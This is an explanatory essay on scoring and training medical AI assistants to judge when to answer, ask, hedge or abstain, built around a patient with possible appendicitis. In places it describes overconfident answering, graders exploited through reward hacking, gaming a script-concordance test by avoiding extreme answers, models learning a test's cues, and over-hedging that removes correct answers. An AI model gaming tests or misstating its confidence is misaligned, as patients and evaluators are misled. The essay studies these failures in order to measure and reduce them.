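Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They added a safeguard that has the model answer twice and abstain if the answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61. When the question stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

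### Why silence is the wrong comparison

For the man with stomach pain, the scheme has the same weakness as Chow's rule, because it penalizes every wrong answer equally. Under this scheme, the assistant should tell him at t = 0.75 that the pain will go away by itself, and at t = 0.90 it should say "I don't know". Neither reply includes advice on what to do if the pain moves.

The scheme also gives the same score of 0 to "I don't know", "Has the pain moved?" and "Go to hospital if it gets worse", although the last could save him from a burst appendix. If a list counted as correct whenever it included the final diagnosis, a model could get full marks by listing everything. If the list gives a percentage for each diagnosis, a grader can use the Brier score, but that is not very sensitive to errors about unlikely dangers.

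Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories correct, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete, because models can also express uncertainty by hedging or asking questions. Ideally, they would base penalties on real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users.

### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric can give credit for a good question or a clear plan. For HealthBench, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The conversations come with 48,562 scoring criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion adds or subtracts points for something specific, such as advising a patient to seek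 urgent care when appropriate. Another model checks whether an answer meets each criterion.

HealthBench Professional does the same for questions from clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations to 525, and warns of a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models also publishes the benchmark. According to *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026), the grader adds up the points for the criteria an answer meets and divides the total by the maximum available.

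Because the points are added together, points earned on other criteria can offset a serious omission. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, instead sets a threshold for meeting criteria jointly. *GAPS* (2025) also objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion more than another.

Rubrics can favour answers that mention a lot. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that length can influence automated grading. Many criteria also give full points for "at least one of the following", so a model that asks only the least useful of three questions scores as well as one that asks all three. When Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items, scores fell by 8 to 16 percentage points on the affected conversations. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change, so the flaw may matter more for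 judging whether a model is good enough than for choosing between models.

The AI grader can also give credit too easily. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit that three stronger models all rejected. In about a third, the answer met only one part of a criterion that required several. In about a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not meet the criterion. A grader like this might accept "see a doctor if you are worried" as a plan for when to return.

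A rubric can also miss serious mistakes that its writers did not anticipate. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model to insert one medical error into each answer in a set, then scored both versions with the same rubric. The most common result was a tie. With each tie counted as half a win, the original answer won about 60% of the time on HealthBench and close to half the time on HealthBench Professional. Some ties may be reasonable, because clinicians thought the errors would change the diagnosis or treatment in only about 80% of their reviews.

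Rubrics often covered under-triage, but wrong doses and numerical cut-offs were harder to anticipate. A rubric could miss a similar error in a waiting plan. A plan that told the man to see a doctor after three days instead of the next morning would get full marks if the rubric checked only for a time limit.

How a grader treats missing follow-up advice can also change the result. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases* found that 56.4% of models' answers fully matched the reference answer. When the researchers also counted omissions against the answers, mostly details such as surveillance and reassessment, the figure fell to 45.5%. The prompt did not explicitly ask for those details and limited the explanation to 50 words, so the lower figure partly penalises models for following instructions.

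### Script concordance tests

Medical schools also assess judgement under uncertainty with script concordance tests. Students read a case and a possible diagnosis or action, then judge how a new fact changes its likelihood. *Medmarks* (2026) describes a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). A panel of experienced clinicians answers the same questions, and answers that only some of them chose receive partial credit.

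The usual method scores an answer by dividing the number of experts who chose it by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose ten doctors are considering whether the man has appendicitis and learn that his pain has moved to the lower right.

| Effect on the likelihood of appendicitis | Doctors | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change (0) | 1 | 0.17 |
| More likely (+1) | 6 | 1 |
| Much more likely (+2) | 3 | 0.50 |

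McCoy and colleagues built a test of 750 such questions for language models and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9%. The models tested, all now old, matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They chose extreme answers too often, especially the models tuned for reasoning, and gave weight to new facts that should have changed nothing.

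A developer could exploit that pattern by telling a model never to answer −2 or +2. If panels rarely favour the extremes, this would raise the model's score without improving its judgement. The words on the scale are also vague. On the lower estimate used earlier, pain that has moved raises the man's risk of appendicitis from 4% to about 8%. One doctor might call that "much more likely" because the risk has doubled, and another only "more likely" because appendicitis is still improbable.

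An answer that agrees with doctors can also be wrong. The practitioners Morgan and colleagues surveyed overestimated every probability they were asked about, so a panel like that could mark down a well-calibrated model. Small panels make the credit less reliable. *ER-Reason* (2025) used three emergency physicians because a large panel of specialists is hard to recruit, and with three, one doctor's opinion can move an answer from no credit to half credit.

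Because the test also supplies the new fact, it can show whether a model sensibly interprets pain that has moved, but not whether the model would have asked if the pain had moved.

### Cases that unfold in steps

Evaluators can see when a model commits to an answer by giving it the facts of a case in stages. One of the researchers behind the PrIME-LLM score, which is based on staged teaching cases, told Medical Economics that many evaluations overstate how ready models are because they focus on final answers. A staged version of the man's case could give credit at hour eight for asking about the pain or setting out a plan, then require the model to send him to hospital at hour twenty, once the pain was worse.

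A model can do well on a staged test by always asking for the next stage, because benchmark cases usually have one. Scoring models on how often they ask questions makes this worse. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports that BODHI, a framework designed to make models more willing to seek context, raised one model's rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. That could be an improvement, but the rate alone doesn't show whether the model also asks when it should act. A staged test therefore needs a penalty for delay and some cases in which the first message is enough to act on.

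### Four replies, scored two ways

A more direct method is to estimate how much harm each reply is likely to do. Here are four possible replies to the man:

- Reassurance: "This is a stomach bug. It will pass by tomorrow."
- Long list: ten possible causes, with a stomach bug first and appendicitis further down. It says the cause is uncertain, asks whether the pain has moved, and ends "see a doctor if you are worried".
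- Waiting plan: "Nobody can tell yet what this is. If the pain gets worse or moves to the lower right, go to an emergency department straight away."
- Hospital now: "This could be appendicitis. Go to hospital now."

A simple rubric might give one point each for saying that the cause is uncertain, naming the most likely cause, naming appendicitis, asking whether the pain has moved, and saying when to go to hospital.

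The expected-harm calculation again counts a needless examination as 1 unit and a missed appendicitis as 9. It uses the earlier figures for a twelve-hour wait and leaves out any harm from delay. It assumes that nobody writes back and that everyone told to go to hospital immediately does so. It also assumes that, of the men who get worse, none go to hospital after the reassurance, 30% go after the long list and 70% go after the waiting plan, though these percentages are invented.

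| Reply | Rubric points (out of 5) | Expected harm per man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long list | 4 | 0.29 |
| Hospital now | 3 | 0.96 |
| Waiting plan | 2 | 0.20 |
| Reassurance | 1 | 0.36 |

The long list scores highest on the rubric because it covers the most points, and the waiting plan does the least harm because more of the men who need care get it. "Hospital now" does the most harm but scores second on the rubric, which deducts nothing for 9,600 needless examinations among 10,000 men.

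A physician could improve the rubric by giving more points for the plan and deducting points for needless urgency. The weights would then represent how harmful each mistake is, so it would be clearer to state those harms directly.

Expected harm can be manipulated too, mainly through its inputs. If a missed appendicitis is counted as equal to more than about 60 needless examinations, rather than 9, "hospital now" becomes the best of the four replies. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer a figure that high, while a health service with crowded emergency departments might choose a much lower one. The probability of appendicitis also has to come from a source other than the model under test, because a model that understated the risk could make its own reassurance look safe.

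The share of men who return after each reply matters just as much. If more of the men who get worse came back after the long list than after the waiting plan, the list would do less harm, but nobody can tell whether they would by reading the replies. Scoring only one message also undervalues questions, because a question helps only if the man answers and the assistant then gives better advice.

### When experts disagree

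Stating how much each error matters doesn't make people agree on it. In Farrow and colleagues' study, two clinical reviewers judged whether each inserted error would change the diagnosis or treatment, and agreed on 69% of 117 pairs of answers. Their disagreements were concentrated in four kinds of error, including overconfidence, unsupported extra diagnoses and over-triage. When those four were excluded, agreement rose to 84%. Clinicians therefore seem to disagree most about some of the qualities that separate a cautious answer from a committed one.

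An answer that differs from the majority view may still be safe. In *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication*, 68 of 160 chatbot answers differed from what most experts chose, but the researchers recorded no safety concern for 19 of the 68.

One option is to give partial credit, as script concordance tests do. If six of ten doctors would let the man wait and four would examine him today, neither reply should score zero. But the split doesn't show why the doctors disagree. Some may think appendicitis is more likely, while others may agree on the probability but worry more about missing it. Researchers could separate the two by asking each doctor how likely appendicitis is and what probability would be high enough to act on. They could then check the probability estimates against what happened to similar patients. The thresholds for acting depend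 partly on values, and the man's values may matter more than the doctors'.

### What the final diagnosis cannot show

The final diagnosis is a poor way to settle such disagreements. Suppose 10,000 men with the same symptoms get the waiting plan and 400 of them have appendicitis. A grader who goes by the final diagnosis will mark the advice wrong for those 400 and right for the other 9,600, although the assistant knew the same facts and wrote the same words each time. The 400 include 252 men who got worse and went in for care, as the plan told them to.

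People who know how a case ended also tend to overestimate how easy the ending was to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A benchmark can guard against this by showing its panel only what the man had said by hour eight, instead of the whole record as in Safe-Psych, and recording the panel's judgement before they learn the diagnosis.

Outcomes are still useful for comparing ways of responding across many patients. Researchers could give one group the long list and another the waiting plan, then compare the average harm in each. With the figures above, they would need about 3,300 men in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark with a few dozen cases of abdominal pain is too small for this, so it has to score each reply on whether it was reasonable given what the assistant knew.

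### Reporting both errors, coverage and delay

A single score hides the trade-off between missing disease and sending healthy people to hospital. A benchmark could report the two errors separately, as ClinDet-Bench does for answering too soon and abstaining needlessly. It should also report coverage (here, the share of people the assistant tells what to do) and how long people who need care wait before seeking it.

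The table gives these figures for 10,000 men. The last row is for an assistant that asks whether the pain has moved and gives no advice until the man replies. Sixty percent of the men reply.

| Reply | Appendicitis missed (of 400) | Needless examinations (of 9,600) | Coverage | Delay before going in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassurance | 400 | 0 | 100% | Nobody goes |
| Long list | 292 | 288 | 0% | Up to 12 hours |
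| Waiting plan | 148 | 672 | 100% | Up to 12 hours |
| Hospital now | 0 | 9,600 | 100% | None |
| Question first | 246 | 1,152 | 60% | A few minutes |

The waiting plan makes fewer errors of both kinds than the question, but the men it sends to hospital arrive hours later. Someone who thinks that delay is dangerous could reasonably prefer the question. With only a single score, they could not have weighed the delay against the errors themselves.

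Reporting all four figures also makes the results harder to manipulate. An assistant that reduces both errors by advising only on easy cases will have lower coverage, and one that waits until the illness is obvious will have a longer delay. A benchmark could then calculate total harm by weighting the different harms in several ways, much as Kalai and colleagues test several penalties, to show whether the best reply changes.

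If delay is measured from the first message, an assistant that sends everyone to hospital immediately will always look fastest. It would be fairer to measure delay from the first stage at which a panel that didn't know the diagnosis thought the patient should go to hospital.

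## Whether good judgement about committing can be trained

If a program can score non-committal answers, such as questions and waiting plans, developers can also use that score as a reward to train a model to give better ones. So far researchers have trained models in simpler skills: saying "I don't know", stating their confidence honestly, and asking questions that lead to the right diagnosis. Their experiments use open models with at most 14 billion parameters, probably far smaller than the leading assistants, so the results are better evidence of what each method encourages than of how well it could work.

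### Why ordinary training favours answering

Developers usually train an assistant first on example conversations, most of which contain an answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this training on Llama 3.1 8B, using four sets of factual questions. Before the training, the model got 53% of the questions wrong and declined to answer 15%. Afterwards, it got 75% wrong and declined none.

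Many developers then train the model on which replies people prefer, which may make the problem worse. In Bhise and colleagues' experiment, parents trusted a doctor less for saying "not sure". A rater who reacts the same way would prefer a confident guess to an admission of uncertainty.

The last stage of training is often reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 general-knowledge questions. The model's accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, but its calibration error was 0.37, the same as the share of its answers that were wrong. Its confidence was also no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it was probably stating close to 100% confidence every time.

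### What developers say they want

Published rules for assistants set a different standard. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says that admitting uncertainty or asking a clarifying question is better than giving a confident answer that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also warns against needless caveats and clarifying questions, and says that an unhelpful reply is not automatically safe.

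These aims are not evidence of how the models behave. In Handler and colleagues' tests, models from both companies often answered when they should have abstained or asked.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest remedy is to add training examples in which the right answer is "I don't know". Wei and colleagues tested a version of this, named R-Tuning after an earlier method. They had the model answer each training question 256 times. If it never got the question right, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" and trained the model on that.

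The table gives averages over the four question sets, without access to documents. The model declined to answer the remaining questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B wrong | Qwen2.5-7B right | Llama 3.1 8B wrong | Llama 3.1 8B right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 61.4% | 22.7% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| Examples with answers only | 78.7% | 21.3% | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Examples with "I don't know" | 11.3% | 9.8% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
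| Reward for right or wrong | 70.6% | 28.6% | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Three-way reward | 12.9% | 18.6% | 20.5% | 31.0% |

The examples with "I don't know" greatly reduced Qwen's wrong answers but also removed more than half of its right ones. The labels alone don't explain this over-hedging, because a question kept its real answer if the model got it right even once in 256 attempts. The model may have learned to say "I don't know" to any question that resembled those it had failed.

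The models over-hedged much less when they could read retrieved documents. Qwen then lost only about 1 point of accuracy, but it still got 36% of the questions wrong, down from 47%. Wei and colleagues also trained the models on reasoning the models had generated themselves, choosing examples that ended in "I don't know" for the questions they could not answer. Without documents, Qwen kept its right answers but still got 48% of the questions wrong, and Llama got slightly more questions wrong than before.

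### Separate rewards for right, wrong and unsure

TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model answers the same question several times and learns from how each reply's score compares with the average.

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score −1, so training treats them the same. When another reply in the group is right, "I don't know" scores below average and becomes rarer. This reward never makes it more common, and in the experiments it almost disappeared.

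With the three-way reward, "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer and lower than a right one. Training therefore encourages it on questions the model always gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer. Wei and colleagues saw both effects during training. The reward protects against over-hedging in a way that training on fixed examples does not. Qwen trained with the reward gave almost as few wrong answers as it did with R-Tuning and nearly twice as many right ones, while Llama kept nearly all the right answers it had started with.

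The protection is incomplete. On the hardest question set, Qwen declined 91% of the questions and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

### A reward for honest confidence

"I don't know" is a crude way to express doubt, because it treats a 10% chance of being right the same as a 45% chance. Damani and colleagues instead have the model give an answer and a confidence q, and they subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

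reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states its true probability, so doing that gives the best score. The reward is then p², which is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

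Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues show that using the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, in place of the Brier penalty can also encourage wrong answers. A model would then score better by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence than by giving its best answer, unless the best answer had more than about a 65% chance of being right.

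The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 20,000 questions mentioned above, each with a set of paragraphs to read. A third of the questions lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs, and another third lacked both. The model was right 62% of the time, about as often as the model trained with the ordinary reward, but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Instructing the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34.

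Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the method to lists. They trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 medical cases to give three diagnoses, each with its own confidence. The reward was the number of correct diagnoses minus the average Brier penalty. Several diagnoses could count as correct because the reference answer was a set of plausible conditions.

The model's lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 when the researchers asked a single-answer model three times. But its first diagnosis was right 43% of the time, versus 55% for the single-answer model. A developer who judged the models by their first answer would choose the single-answer model, despite its poorer lists.

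The list model also tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. On general-knowledge questions with missing paragraphs, fewer than 30% of its lists contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. Its calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. For the man with stomach pain, confidences that add up to 100% across three causes would give zero probability to a twisted testicle or any other cause missing from the list.

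### Which answer each reward favours

Suppose an assistant tells the man that his pain will go away by itself. This has a 0.85 chance of being right at hour eight and, if he has got worse, a 0.64 chance at hour twenty. The last row is for another patient, whose most likely diagnosis has a probability of only 0.40. The numbers in brackets are average rewards.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Three-way reward | Correctness with Brier penalty |
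| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | Answer (0.85) | Answer (0.70) | Answer, stating 85% (0.72) |
| 0.64 | Answer (0.64) | Answer (0.28) | Answer, stating 64% (0.41) |
| 0.40 | Answer (0.40) | "I don't know" (0) | Answer, stating 40% (0.16) |

The three-way reward favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above one half. A developer can raise that cut-off by increasing the penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues do with their confidence targets.

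The rewards in the last two columns are closely related. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, an answer with 100% confidence earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an answer with 0% confidence earns 0 either way. These are TruthRL's three rewards, so TruthRL is the same scheme for a model that can express only complete confidence or none.

All three rewards, like Chow's rule for handing over, treat every wrong answer as equally bad, so they favour telling the man who has got worse that his pain will pass. A developer could avoid this by rewarding the advice instead, and deducting more for a missed appendicitis than for a needless examination.

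### PCQC: credit for questions the model did not ask

Rewarding only the final diagnosis teaches a model little about which questions to ask. If a consultation ends well, every question in it gets credit, including the useless ones, and a better question that the model never asked gets none. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, address both problems by using patient facts that the model cannot see. At each turn of a practice consultation, the training works like this:

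1. The model drafts four possible replies, usually questions.
2. A second model, which has the patient's full list of facts, answers all the questions.
3. A third model reads the conversation with each question and answer added, and estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis.
4. Each question gets credit for how far its estimate is above the average of the four, measured in standard deviations. A question below the average gets negative credit.
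5. The consultation continues with the first question only.

Suppose the man does have appendicitis. The third model might put the probability of appendicitis at 0.20 given his answer about whether the pain has moved, 0.10 given his answer about whether anyone else at home is ill, 0.08 given what he last ate and 0.06 given his answer about allergies. The average is 0.11, so the first question gets a credit of about +1.4 and the last about −0.8. The model learns to prefer the first question even if the one it actually asked was about allergies.

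Unlike expected information gain, PCQC rewards only movement towards the right diagnosis, but neither measures whether the answer changes what the patient should do. The credit also depends on one patient's answer. If a patient has appendicitis but the pain hasn't moved yet, asking whether it has moved would probably earn negative credit, even though the question was sensible. Such cases should average out over many patients.

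Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,256 cases adapted from medical exams and compared PCQC with training on the final diagnosis alone.

| | Average accuracy on four test sets | Average questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 49.5% | 1.5 |
| Final diagnosis only (GRPO) | 58.7% | 2.3 |
| ATPO, which explores several branches of a consultation | 58.9% | 1.2 |
| PCQC | 63.1% | 1.5 |

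The improvement is less certain than it appears from the averages. When the researchers compared one PCQC model with one GRPO model case by case, PCQC was clearly better only on MedQA, by 5.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 8.7). They had also used MedQA to develop the method and choose which version of the model to keep. The intervals for the other three sets included zero, although two had only about 150 cases each.

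The evidence for crediting unasked questions is better. With the same amount of training, crediting all four questions gave an average accuracy of 63.0%, against 60.0% for crediting only the question asked. The third model's estimates were also informative. In 128 cases, continuing from its highest-rated question led to the right diagnosis 65% of the time, compared with 61% for a question chosen at random.

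### TrustMed-RL and Dr. Assistant

TrustMed-RL trains a model to carry out a whole investigation. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, built simulated consultations from published reports of rare diseases. Their 8-billion-parameter model can interview the patient, order examinations and tests, consult specialists, search medical literature, and finally give a diagnosis or defer to a clinician. The main rewards are:

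| How the case ends | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis | Up to 1, depending on how many of the available image reports the model obtained |
| Wrong diagnosis after some investigation | 0 |
| Wrong diagnosis without any investigation | −0.05 |
| Deferral on a case that earlier test models could not solve | 0.15, rising to 0.45 during training |
| The same kind of deferral on any other case | −0.05 |

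A correct diagnosis earns only 0.10 if the model obtained none of the available image reports, which discourages guessing. But the rewards barely discourage wrong diagnoses. Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to a case being in the unsolved group. Late in training, deferring then earns 0.5 × 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.20 on average. If the model has all the reports, it therefore earns more on average by giving a diagnosis whenever that diagnosis has more than a 20% chance of being right.

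On 2,500 test cases, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 24.7% to 37.1%. When success also required at least half of the available test findings, the score rose from 18.8% to 32.5%. GPT-5 scored 54.2% and 43.2% on the same two measures. These tests gave no credit for deferring, so they cannot show whether the model learned to defer at the right time.

*Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Chinese technology company Baidu that suggests questions for doctors to ask. The researchers turned clinical guidelines into 11 structured guides, each starting from one symptom, that together cover about 60 diseases. They used the guides to create 11,000 questions and answers for fine-tuning and 36,688 turns of dialogue for reinforcement learning. Another model scores each reply on how closely its reasoning and question match the reference. The reward also falls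 for every diagnosis or piece of information that isn't in the guide.

After five rounds of questions, Dr. Assistant's suggested diagnoses covered 51% of the correct ones, compared with 47% for GPT-5, on a measure that gives partial credit for related diseases. Fine-tuning alone had lowered the original model's score from 43% to 39%, so the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Physicians also compared single questions from the two models at 147 points in real consultations. They preferred Dr. Assistant's question in 37% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 22%, and rated the rest as ties.

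Rewarding similarity to a reference can give a low score to a good question that the reference doesn't contain. The penalty also discourages the model from mentioning any disease outside the guide, including rare and dangerous ones.

None of these three reward schemes gives credit for a waiting plan. A model trained with any of them could learn to ask the man about his pain without learning to tell him what to do if it moves.

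### How realistic the practice patients are

All three projects use language models to simulate patients. In PCQC, the simulated patient has to answer only from a list of recorded facts or reply that it cannot answer. Li and colleagues checked 512 of its answers and accepted only 395 as supported by the facts, limited to what the question asked and free of hints about the diagnosis. The model being trained also sees the answer options, which a real patient would not provide.

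TrustMed-RL separates what a patient could report from what a doctor would have to find, and it withholds findings made after treatment began. This is more realistic, but the facts still come from a case report written after the diagnosis was known, which probably leaves out many of the irrelevant details a worried person would mention.

Dr. Assistant's test patients come from real cases, but Guo and colleagues excluded any that needed a biopsy or further examination, so an assistant could solve every remaining case by asking questions alone. The test included no patient like the man at hour eight, for whom the right conclusion is that nobody can tell yet.

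In Bean and colleagues' study, results with simulated patients did not predict how well real people did with the same chatbots. These gains might not carry over to real people either.

### Questions without end

None of the three rewards penalizes the model for each question, so without fixed limits, training might produce endless interviews. PCQC allows ten turns, including the final answer, and TrustMed-RL allows up to ten questions and twenty steps of investigation.

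Within those limits, the results differ on efficiency. PCQC asked a third fewer questions than the model trained only on final diagnoses, perhaps because better questions let it finish sooner. Reinforcement learning made TrustMed-RL more thorough but less efficient. Its average number of investigation steps rose from 10.2 to 17.8, while the number of actions that revealed something new about the patient rose only from 7.7 to 8.5. Some of the extra steps were literature searches, which could help without revealing anything about the patient.

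Dr. Assistant's coverage of the correct diagnoses was almost the same after three, five and ten rounds of questions. Guo and colleagues present this as evidence of consistency, but it also means that a real patient would have been better off if the model had stopped after three rounds, because the next seven barely improved the diagnoses.

### Confidence on unfamiliar diseases

Calibration training only partly carries over to new subjects. Damani and colleagues tested their model on six other sets of questions, including science and mathematics. Its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with the ordinary reward. That is much better, but still seven times its error on familiar questions. An error of 21 points could turn a true probability of 64% into a stated 85%, which would make the man whose pain had got worse look as safe as he did at hour eight.

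Damani and colleagues also tried starting a mathematics model's training with 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. On unfamiliar subjects, the model's confidence then matched its accuracy more closely, with calibration error falling from 0.25 to 0.18, but its accuracy fell from 51% to 44%.

There is less evidence for medicine. Puri and colleagues' list model had a calibration error of only 0.01 for its first diagnosis, but the test cases came from the same collection as the training cases. Li and colleagues tested PCQC on skin cases from a separate source and found an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 68% for GRPO. This is some evidence about diagnosis on new cases, but not about confidence, which PCQC does not train. A better test would be to leave whole diseases out of training and then check the model's confidence on patients who have them.

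### Learning the test's cues

A model can also learn to recognise how researchers remove information instead of noticing that it is missing. For example, a model trained on messages like Afrasyab's, many of which broke off mid-word, could learn to ask a question only when a sentence is incomplete.

Damani and colleagues avoided one such cue by giving every question eight paragraphs, however many relevant ones they had removed, so the model couldn't detect the gap by counting. Zhan and colleagues took similar care with TrustMed-RL, which must instead detect when an image shows the wrong body part or comes from the wrong type of scan. They showed the model the same case with correct and swapped images at different times, so it couldn't memorise which cases to reject. They also tested it with swapped images from a separate collection.

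The model's performance on this task nevertheless fell during reinforcement learning. It caught 82% of images from the wrong type of scan, down from 92%, and 53% of images of the wrong body part, down from 73%. False alarms also fell, from 3.9% to 2.2%, so the model may have become less likely to flag images in general. Its diagnostic accuracy improved at the same time, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have missed the decline.

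TrustMed-RL rewards the model for deferring on cases that the test models failed to solve even with complete evidence. The model therefore learns to hand over difficult cases, which is useful, but an early complaint may involve a common disease that can't be identified yet because facts are missing.

A model could be trained on pairs of early medical complaints that lack the same fact, where that fact could change the advice in only one of them. For instance, two men might both leave out whether their pain has moved, but the second has already described symptoms that mean he should go to hospital. A model that reacts only to the missing fact would question both men, while one that had learned to judge whether the answer could change its advice would send the second man to hospital at once.
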